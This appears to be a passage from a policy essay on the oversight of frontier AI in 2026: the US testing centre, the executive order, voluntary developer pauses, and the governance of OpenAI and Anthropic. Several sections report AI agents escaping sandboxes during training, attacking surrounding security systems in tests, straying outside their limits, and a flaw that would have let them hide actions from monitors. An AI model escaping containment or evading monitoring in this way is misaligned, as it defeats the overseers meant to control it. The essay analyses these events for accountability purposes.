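An order against an AI model depends partly on facts, such as whether a jailbreak works and whether other models could do the same damage, and partly on how much risk the public should accept in return for the model's benefits. Elected governments have a good claim to decide how much risk is acceptable, but being elected doesn't help them measure a model's hacking ability.

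In the earlier numerical example, a conflicted official restricted a system when the chance of harm exceeded 5% instead of 10%, and nobody else knew the official's estimate. Suppose a separate body now publishes an estimate of 7%. The official still gains from restricting the system, but has to explain in public why 7% is enough. If the official can press that body to publish 11% instead, the restriction looks justified, and outsiders are worse off than with no estimate because they trust the published one. If the body keeps its estimate secret, the estimate may still improve the decision, but nobody else can use it to check the decision.

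The National Transportation Safety Board investigates air accidents and is independent of the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA. The nearest American equivalent for AI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Department of Commerce, which issued the order against Fable 5.

### A small centre with no power to give orders

The Biden administration created the centre in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the president ordered agencies on 29 September to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency.

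The centre's staff test models, often before release, for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They cannot block a release, and developers take part voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with the centre since the Biden administration. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, according to ABC Color's *EE.UU. acuerda con Google, Microsoft y xAI revisar sus modelos de IA* (2026). Chris Fall, then the centre's director, said independent and rigorous measurement was essential for understanding the most advanced AI, according to Expansión's *Trump impone el "filtro" del gobierno* (2026).

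The centre has $10 million a year for this work, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). That would pay for 25 skilled testers if each costs $400,000 a year including computing, which is only a guess. The work is also getting harder. Sayash Kapoor, who studies AI evaluation, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely AI agents behave when they carry out tasks on their own. A tester who checks only that an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake it made while booking it.

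An underfunded testing centre also has to rely on resources from the companies it tests. Anthropic's promises in June included computing power for joint research, which would be useful but would make the testers more dependent on a developer.

NIST has also taken on more promotional work. It runs a separate consortium of outside organisations that dropped "safety" from its name in May and will now concentrate on "AI innovation and adoption", according to The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026). This is a milder version of the conflict at the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and licensed nuclear power, because the consortium doesn't license anything. The name change also isn't evidence that anyone has weakened a test.

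### The executive order of 2 June

In late May, President Trump cancelled a signing ceremony for an order on testing advanced AI models after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks lobbied against the draft overnight, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Musk and Zuckerberg both run companies that develop AI models, so they had a stake in a weak review. Trump said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. The May draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, and some in the industry had wanted 14. The version he signed on 2 June allows up to 30, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR.

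The order Trump signed, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to design a voluntary review. The NSA's director uses a classified benchmark to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the government helps choose. The Commerce Department and NIST have only a consulting role, and the order doesn't mention CAISI.

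The NSA has its own conflict of interest because its work includes breaking into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones. A model that is good at finding software flaws is therefore both a threat to it and a useful tool. American media had reported by May that the agency was already testing Mythos. It might be tempted to prolong a review while few others have the model, or to treat a developer leniently because it wants the developer's next model. The order provides for limits on how the government may use a model under review, which would help if officials made them strict. The NSA is also part of the Pentagon, which was in court against Anthropic. But the NSA probably knows more about hacking than any civilian agency, so its role again involves Vermeule's trade-off between expertise and neutrality.

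Trump also wrote that nothing in this part of the order authorised compulsory licensing of new models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence to export Fable and Mythos. The two are legally compatible, because the clause limits only the new review and the order preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. A developer that reads only the order would still be misled about what the government can do.

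### A confidential review

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the review framework was final but would not describe it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the White House now intends to keep the framework secret. She points out that developers cannot tell what makes a model "covered", when the 30 days begin, what happens if the government has not finished by then, or how to appeal. The government also has not published how it chose the roughly 100 organisations that have early access.

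There is a good argument for keeping some of this secret. A detailed report on how a model breaks into a bank's systems would help criminals, and a developer that has seen the benchmark can train a model to pass it. De Mooy accepts that officials should classify some technical details, but she notes that export rules have for decades included public thresholds for encryption and computer hardware while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified. Hacking ability is harder to measure than the length of an encryption key, so a public threshold for AI would be less precise. Officials could still disclose that a review took place, how long it lasted and how it ended. Those facts would be of little use to an attacker, and outsiders need them to judge whether officials treat developers alike.

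### The White House takes a larger part

In April, days after the centre's new director was appointed, the White House asked him to resign. He had been a researcher at Anthropic, and some officials thought the administration's feud with the company was the reason, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources. His background also raised a conflict-of-interest concern, because the centre compares Anthropic's models with its competitors', and a recent employee may own shares in the company or feel loyal to it. Recusal is the usual remedy, but it would have kept him out of much of the centre's most important work this year. His replacement resigned after a few months, and in November the head of NIST was still acting director.

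The same story says that White House officials made the centre take down its May announcement about Google, Microsoft and xAI while they finished the executive order. In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the executive order. It kept testing models and advising other agencies. The instruction seems to have come a few days before Lutnick signed the order against Fable, so his own testers could no longer tell the public what they knew about the model when he signed it. Nothing suggests that officials planned this.

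The pause in publishing reports has outlasted its original explanation. The framework was finished in August, and members of Congress began asking that month why the reports had stopped. In November the centre was still not publishing. A temporary pause with no end date works much like a ban, though officials may say that they are still carrying out the order.

In October, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters summary of that report, says they would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department for the move. A senior Commerce official said that six months earlier Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios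 to help manage the centre. On 8 November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

### Influence or independence

Critics of the arrangement fear that political appointees could alter the centre's findings or play them down to please the technology industry. An administration in a dispute with one developer might also want that developer's models to look worse. No public evidence shows that anyone has changed a finding. But testers who have seen one director forced out and the reports stopped may become more cautious without being told to, which would be very hard to detect.

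Supporters reply, with some justification, that a centre close to the president might get more attention and money. During the Fable dispute, officials issued an order about a day after Amazon's warning, and testers who work nearby can correct a mistaken technical claim before anyone acts on it. Moving the testers would also mean they no longer answered to Lutnick, who signed that order, but they would answer instead to the White House, where officials defended it.

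Testers who advise on an urgent decision have to work closely with the people making it, and can reasonably do so in private. Anyone reviewing that decision three months later should be able to publish unwelcome findings without losing their job. The centre could perhaps have done both in 2025, when it was still publishing, but by November 2026 only the advisory role was left.

Developers have been among the centre's strongest supporters. In June OpenAI called for it to have more resources and responsibilities, and its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, praised the centre's testing. OpenAI may well be right, since outside experts also think the centre is underfunded. But the company also had reason to prefer a civilian centre that it works with voluntarily to security officials who might delay its models. A good result from government testers also helps sell a model. Anthropic, for example,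 quoted the centre's praise for Fable's safeguards. A developer can't dismiss the centre's staff, as the factories in Gujarat could dismiss a strict auditor, but it can give them less access next time.

### The British institute

Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work with about eight times the money.

| | US centre | UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $10 million | About $80 million |
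| Parent department | Commerce | Science, Innovation and Technology |
| Publishes assessments of models | Stopped in June 2026 | Yes |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Can block a release | No | No |

In late 2024 the two bodies published joint assessments of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so the American centre's silence is a recent policy that government testing does not require.

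The British institute is not very independent formally either. It is part of a government department that also promotes AI and wants investment from the companies whose models the institute tests. The institute relies on those companies for early access, as it did when testing Fable's safeguards before the launch. If it publishes a harsh report, the developer can offer less time or fewer details for the next model, so the institute has a reason to be tactful. More money helps it find problems but doesn't reduce its dependence on the companies for access.

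The British institute's main advantage is that it can publish findings about American models without asking the White House. It could therefore offer a useful second opinion on an American restriction, although Britain has its own reasons to stay on good terms with Washington. The institute's independence from its own government is also largely untested, because it has not yet had to say publicly that a British minister was wrong to take a model off the market.

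### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton reports to the president and to the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The other members include Emil Michael, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members.

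The administration has not published anything that gives the force power to restrict a model or lift a restriction. The force's job is to coordinate federal policy and to report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities and the role government should play. Counting from the announcement, the report is due around 1 February 2027. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026), the force will also look at how companies report hacks and other incidents and how the government could respond better under its existing powers. Its members already have considerable powers in their own agencies, so the force could influence a restriction without being able to order one.

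Trump told the force to keep America leading the world in AI and to protect the interests of all Americans. These aims can conflict when a leading American model turns out to be dangerous. Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high". That view is reasonable, but it makes him more likely to notice the drawbacks of a restriction.

Michael's membership raises a more specific problem, because if the force discusses when the government should restrict a developer, he will be advising on a policy that could vindicate or discredit his own memorandum on Anthropic. Kupor was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a large venture capital firm, as Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* notes. That job may affect how he sees the industry, though it doesn't prove he has a financial interest in it now. Trump has also asked his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for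 a report on AI's risks. One of the council's chairs is David Sacks, who needed a waiver for his investments when he worked in the White House.

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that choosing Clayton and Michael frames AI model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy. A national security focus suits a model that can break into banks, but it is less suited to checking whether officials were right to restrict that model. None of the leaders named in October came from the Commerce Department or its testing centre.

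## Developers that pause and restart their own models

OpenAI and Anthropic also restricted their own models in 2026, without a government order, after their AI agents got onto the internet or into other organisations' systems during training or testing. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, was the most seriously affected. Each company decided for itself what to stop and, later, whether it was safe to restart.

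### What OpenAI stopped

| What OpenAI stopped | When | Restart |
|---|---|---|
| Staff use of a model built for long tasks | Before 20 July | Limited use back by 20 July |
| Research runs in which its best models could execute code or reach the internet | July | Case by case |
| Reinforcement learning on new models meant for release | July to August | After two weeks |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | By 18 August | 28 August |
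| Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September | 1 October |

In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and gets rewarded for good results. It often runs code and uses other tools while it learns, so it can do damage long before anyone releases it.

Smaller training runs and evaluations continued during OpenAI's August pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It described the two weeks in the past tense, so the public probably learned of that part only after it had ended. The largest run was still on hold when OpenAI announced the pause, and it restarted ten days later. On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

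The September pause was broader. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI resumed training 11 days later but did not disclose this until 23 October. The main training pauses have ended, though some of the small runs may still be on hold.

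In late September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within OpenAI's limits in internal tests. This may have been the most expensive of OpenAI's decisions, since the company gave up a product launch and not just a few days of training. The October restart covered training and internal use, so it did not settle whether OpenAI would release this model.

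### The rule OpenAI applied

OpenAI decides whether to pause or restart its models under its Preparedness Framework, which it wrote in 2023 and has since revised. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised the first version because it set one threshold for releasing a model and another for training it further (*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*). That distinction matters much more now that agents can cause harm during training.

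A model reaches the highest danger level in cybersecurity, Critical, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The April 2025 version of the framework required OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until the company had specified adequate safeguards.

On 7 August, OpenAI said it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, the model it released in September as GPT-6 Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It promised to slow Astra's development until safeguards were in place. A White House official said that OpenAI had told the administration voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI announced that it had formally rated Astra as Critical and that the model's safeguards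 were sufficient for release.

OpenAI therefore never officially had a Critical model without adequate safeguards, the situation in which its rule requires a halt. The timing may have an innocent explanation, since the extra tests took several weeks and OpenAI put its strictest controls on Astra while they ran. But OpenAI rated the model, designed the safeguards and decided that they were adequate, and a company that controls the timing of all three can follow its rule without ever having to stop.

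Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was also rewriting its safety framework. It had good reason to, because the July break-in exposed dangers during training that its existing safeguards had not contained. But a developer that rewrites its rules while deciding whether to restart a model can also make the restart easier to justify.

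The law gives outsiders only limited power to enforce a developer's safety commitments. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to follow the safety framework they publish under it, and a violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. OpenAI publishes a separate document for this purpose, containing the relevant parts of its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) describes some of the company's internal practices as going beyond current legal requirements, and California probably could not enforce those.

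### How OpenAI judged that it was safe to restart

OpenAI published a fair amount of evidence about Astra. The model refused 91.5% of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, based on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and checked whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did.

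These are large improvements, but OpenAI designed and ran the tests. The second test also measures a failure OpenAI already knew about, and a developer that has just had an embarrassing incident will work hardest to prevent a repeat. OpenAI did not set a figure in advance, in either its August or September announcement, for how much evidence of good behaviour would be enough to restart a large run, so nobody can say that it failed to meet its own standard.

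OpenAI also judged its own past conduct. It said that, based on later testing, the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. That may well be true, but OpenAI has a reason to believe it because it reassures customers. It also doesn't excuse the company, which had not switched those safeguards on where they were needed and admitted that its monitoring had not covered all the training and other runs in which models used tools.

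One new procedure makes it safer for a developer to judge its own models. If monitoring software detects that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't show conclusively within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The burden of proof is on whoever wants to continue, as it was when regulators grounded the 737 MAX before they understood the second crash. OpenAI has not published a comparable rule for restarting a run it has already stopped.

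Before the October restart, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. They succeeded in several ways, reaching the live internet in some cases, and OpenAI fixed the flaws. It then said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out routes that take more effort.

A pilot review earlier in the year by two outside safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two groups had not verified whether the fixes worked. Training had been running for three weeks before the public heard about any of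 this.

### Who can overrule OpenAI's management

OpenAI issued its August announcement in the company's name. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and president, Greg Brockman, repeated the news on social media (The Next Web, *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*), so senior leaders supported the decision. Under OpenAI's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group evaluates models and reports to the company's leaders and a board committee (*All the lab's AI safety plans*, 2025). The chief executive, or someone he chooses, makes the final decision, and the board can reverse it.

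That board committee is the Safety and Security Committee. Most of its formal powers date from October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a public mission as well as profit. Delaware's attorney general agreed not to oppose the change on several conditions. Under those conditions, the committee would belong to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company. It could require safety measures, including halting a model's release even if the company's rules would allow it. On safety questions, the company's directors would have to consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

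On paper, the committee has strong powers, including the explicit power to stop a release. It is less clear whether it could order a pause in training, which is what the long pauses of 2026 were. OpenAI did not mention the committee when it announced the August pause or when it explained the restart.

At the time of the restructuring, the committee had four members:

- Zico Kolter, the chair, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University
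- Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora
- Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of the National Security Agency
- Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former Sony executive

Delaware required the chair to stay off the company's board, though he could attend its meetings. The other three members sat on both boards at the time, so they were overseeing the decisions of a company they also helped to direct. The foundation also owned about 26% of the company. It spends its money on charitable work, so a release doesn't make anyone on the committee rich. But a long pause could leave the foundation with less to give away, which is the same kind of conflict the mayor had in *Ward*.

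### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI's earlier board tested its formal power on 17 November 2023, when four of its six directors removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. The nonprofit board controlled the business completely and had no duty to make money for investors. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no vote.

Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to accept unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. Many of them were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and its collapse would have made those shares nearly worthless. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

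A law firm hired by OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, a former director, later said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

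The episode shows that directors can have the legal right to decide and still lose if staff and investors refuse to accept the decision. But it is an imperfect guide to what would happen if a board stopped a model, because the directors had removed a popular chief executive and given almost no reasons. Employees would probably not resign in large numbers over a two-month delay to a release, particularly if a committee published its evidence. They might do so if a pause lasted a year and destroyed the value of their shares.

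### The three researchers

Employees can also help hold management to account when they disagree with it. In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They had worked on monitoring its models and pushed for outside oversight.

OpenAI suspected the three researchers of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal designs of its models. Its security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages with that person (Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*). A week later, the company dismissed all three. They said they never got a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Balesni believed the company had fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation" (NDTV's *OpenAI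 Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings*).

OpenAI denied this, saying an investigation had found clear violations of its policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described. It also said it had never fired anyone for raising safety concerns, and praised the three for challenging ideas (ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'*, 2026).

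Developers can legitimately keep model designs secret. Anthropic, which had no dispute with these researchers, also withholds its designs from the METR staff it lets into its offices. But OpenAI investigated the alleged breach, judged it and chose what to publish about it, so outsiders cannot tell which side is right. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz observed that most commentators outside the company believed the researchers, but this is better evidence of OpenAI's reputation than of what happened. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, researchers who have doubts about the next restart now have more reason to keep quiet.

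### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic previously had a stricter rule, promising in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, to pause training more powerful models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that the early policies of three developers all set conditions for halting development and allowed later changes.

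Anthropic replaced the promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It no longer commits to pausing if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told *Time* that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop training while others raced ahead. In the new policy, the company argued that if careful developers stop and careless ones don't, the careless ones set the pace and the careful ones lose the ability to do useful safety research. It promised to publish a safety roadmap and regular reports on risk instead. (Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum on the same day, but nothing public connects the two events.)

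In the earlier numerical example, a suspension cost 100 and prevented a harm of 1,000. Suppose competitors' models would cause 80% of that harm anyway. One company's pause would then prevent only 200, and even an impartial decider would pause only if the chance of harm were above 50%, instead of 10%. A developer that bears a fifth of the harm would count only 40 of that 200 against the 100 it would lose, so it wouldn't pause even if it were certain the harm would occur. If every developer paused together, each might still lose 100, but they would prevent the full 1,000.

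Anthropic's argument is sound if its competitors would do most of the damage. But Anthropic estimates their share of the damage itself, and a high estimate lets it keep selling. Critics also pointed out that the new policy drops the promise to pause when competitors are close, which is when the promise matters most. Chris Painter of METR welcomed the extra transparency but feared that without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually with no single moment that set off an alarm.

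Withdrawing a promise openly has some merit. A company that expected to break its promise under pressure would have misled the public by leaving it in place, and investors and officials can now plan on the assumption that Anthropic will not pause alone. But the original promise was useful because it bound Anthropic before the company knew how much a pause would cost. By 2026, it was making the decision with that cost known. OpenAI's framework has had a milder escape clause since 2025, which lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable ones.

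On 31 August 2026, Anthropic said that it had halted cyber evaluations by outside organisations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Its wording suggests that the training pause was probably over by then, but it is less clear whether all the evaluations have resumed. Anthropic's new policy didn't oblige it to stop any of this work, so a developer can pause without a binding promise. The paused work was a fairly small part of its business, and Claude stayed on sale throughout.

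### What Anthropic's trust can do

Anthropic's main safeguard against its own financial interest is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. According to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which Anthropic filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, the trust holds a special share that lets it choose and dismiss a majority of the directors. The share pays nothing and carries no vote on most other matters.

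Anthropic described the trust as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI when it announced that Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, would join. The check is indirect, because the trust can choose directors and give advice but has no published power to halt a training run or withdraw a model. It also cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. To stop a model that management wanted to release, the trustees would have to persuade their directors to act or replace them with directors who would.

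Even the trust's majority on the board was incomplete in early October. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), lists seven seats. The trust had filled three of its four, with Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and former White House official Chris Liddell. Ordinary shareholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi. If the trust's three directors had split from the other three over whether to pause a model, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, would have had the tie-breaking vote in a review of his own decision. The trust could have prevented this by filling its empty seat.

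After the share sale, Anthropic's seven founders will also jointly control 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors the trust doesn't choose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them. If he is right, Anthropic's employees could decide the outcome of a crisis by voting, whereas OpenAI's employees did so by threatening to leave. The trust's governing agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot check all the ways of changing or dissolving it.

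Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks more like a good governance body than an AI safety body. The trustees' backgrounds partly support him, since the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, comes from global health and Bernanke comes from economics. A trustee can notice that a company has broken its word without understanding how a model works, but one who cannot judge the technical evidence will depend on management to explain it. The board does have a safety and risk committee, made up of Narasimhan and Liddell (The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, 2026). Anthropic has also used an exemption from stock exchange rules to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that nominates directors.

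Still, the trust addresses a conflict that disclosure alone would not. The trustees do not gain when the share price rises, unlike the founders, who each own more than 240 million shares. A $10 rise in the price would be worth about $2.4 billion to each of them. (They have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which reduces the personal stake but still leaves a great deal of money.)

### The price of stopping

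Anthropic told investors that it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its mission, even if this lowers the value of their shares. It also said that it regularly has to judge whether a model is safe enough to release and cannot guarantee that it will be right, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. These warnings make it harder for shareholders to complain later about a pause, but they don't reduce its cost.

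A pause could be expensive for Anthropic. It has agreed to pay SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, about $3.1 billion a month for computing once all the capacity is available, which it expects in December (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, 2026). If all of that capacity stood idle for two weeks, Anthropic would waste about $1.4 billion. The direct loss would be smaller because it would still use much of the capacity to serve customers. It would lose more by releasing its next model later than a competitor, because its revenue depends on how much customers use Claude, while many of its computing costs are fixed.

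The share sale adds to the pressure, because a company about to price its shares has a strong reason to avoid announcing a long pause. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while admitting that "capability could outpace safety" (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*, the company estimated that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as what it monitors, and a spokesperson said it would not pass this cost on directly to customers. OpenAI supplied this information itself, but there is little reason to doubt that it lost time and money. A developer that cared only about revenue would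 probably not have paused its main training run.

Still, developers gave up only a limited amount, since the longest interruption with a published start and finish lasted about two weeks and products stayed on the market. A company's willingness to lose two weeks is weak evidence that it would give up a year, or a model that earned most of its revenue. A short pause can even help business, because customers take it as a sign that the next model is unusually powerful and that its maker is careful. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which is better evidence of restraint, although the company still had GPT-6 Astra to sell.

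### Why developers still have to make the first decision

Nobody else could have acted as quickly as OpenAI. It got its worrying results on Astra within a few days and changed its plans overnight. When it lost confidence in its research systems, it knew which runs could reach the internet, so it could stop those and let others continue. The Commerce Department lacked that knowledge in June, and its order against two models affected every customer. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI's own staff, by using the model, caught failures that its existing tests had missed.

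This is a good argument for letting a developer stop its own model without waiting for anyone, but a weaker one for letting the developer decide alone when to restart. A paused run does no harm while someone else reviews the evidence, and the developer's engineers can explain what they know. The main drawback is delay, which could be serious for a large run. Developers would also have some reason to avoid pausing at all if they expected a review to take months. Reviews would therefore need a short deadline.

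A developer that decides for itself whether to restart a model is also prone to a bias that differs from escalation of commitment. OpenAI changed course several times, so it was not simply defending its earlier decisions. But each pause began after a visible problem and ended when the company was satisfied that it had fixed that problem. Its engineers had spent weeks on the repairs and its commercial staff were waiting, so nearly everyone involved had a reason to hope that the repairs had worked.

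### Whether a slowdown would help the leaders

In September, Amodei, Altman and Musk called for the industry to slow down, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Meta's, Mark Zuckerberg, wanted to keep going. A general slowdown would solve the problem in the numerical example, because no developer would lose ground by pausing. It might also benefit the companies that are already ahead, because they may keep their lead and have longer to sell their current models before a cheaper competitor catches up.

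Safety rules could have a similar effect. eWeek suggested that OpenAI's monitoring costs would make it harder for new companies to build the most advanced models. This is more plausible for the fixed costs, such as a security team on call at all hours or separate networks for dangerous runs, because a small developer has less revenue to spread them over. It isn't obvious for the 20% cost, which scales with the amount of computing a developer monitors.

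The leading developers have some good answers. A slowdown that limits only the most powerful models takes away the front-runner's lead, since everyone behind it can keep catching up. In October 2025, Amodei answered David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture by pointing out that the California law Anthropic had supported exempts smaller developers from its main duties, and that start-ups are among his company's most important customers. By Wang's count, more than 1,300 employees of leading developers have signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development. Many of them presumably own shares that would lose value if a slowdown hurt their employers, though they might gain if it protected their employers' lead.

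Opponents of a slowdown have interests too. Nvidia sells the chips that developers need to race each other, and Meta is trying to catch up. Musk's interests are mixed. His AI company competes with Anthropic and OpenAI and might welcome a chance to close the gap, but it also rents Anthropic a great deal of computing. These interests are reasons to check each side's arguments, but they don't show which side is right.

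According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic will let outside evaluators into its offices even if other companies don't, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. Calling for a slowdown therefore requires little of Anthropic until its competitors agree to one. He reads the filing as a statement to investors that Anthropic will lose to those competitors unless its models learn to improve themselves.

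## European authorities that can suspend an AI system

Three years before the US Commerce Department's order against Fable 5, Italy's data protection authority issued an urgent order against ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew the product from Italy and restored access within a month by accepting the authority's conditions. Unlike the Commerce Department, the Italian authority is independent of its government. The European Commission, which gained power over the most advanced models in August 2026, falls between the two in independence, because national governments cannot instruct it but it has its own industrial policy.

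### The order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of subscribers' payment cards. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, learned of this from the press and opened an investigation. On 30 March its president, Pasquale Stanzione, provisionally barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. He acted under Article 58(2)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

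The later decision that fined OpenAI, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), lists the suspected violations behind this order:

- OpenAI had not properly told people what it did with their data.
- It had no legal basis for training its models on personal data.
- ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about real people.
- Nothing checked users' ages, although the service was meant only for people over 13.

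According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, OpenAI had 20 days to report what it had done to comply with the order. The company blocked access from Italy and offered to cooperate. The order covered only data processing, but a chatbot can hardly answer people without processing what they type.

Stanzione signed the order alone, under an emergency rule for when the authority's board cannot meet in time. Il Foglio (2023) explained that such an order lapses unless the full board of four confirms it within a month. OpenAI's managers met the board by video on 5 April, and the board ratified the order on 8 April.

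Three days later, in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), the board said it would suspend the order once OpenAI had met seven conditions, which were due by 30 April. Among other things, OpenAI had to explain its use of data for training, let people object to that use, let them have false information corrected or deleted, and ask users their age. Two further conditions, a plan for properly verifying ages and a publicity campaign in the Italian media, had later deadlines. OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the first seven, and ChatGPT returned to Italy that day.

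### Was it urgent, and was it excessive?

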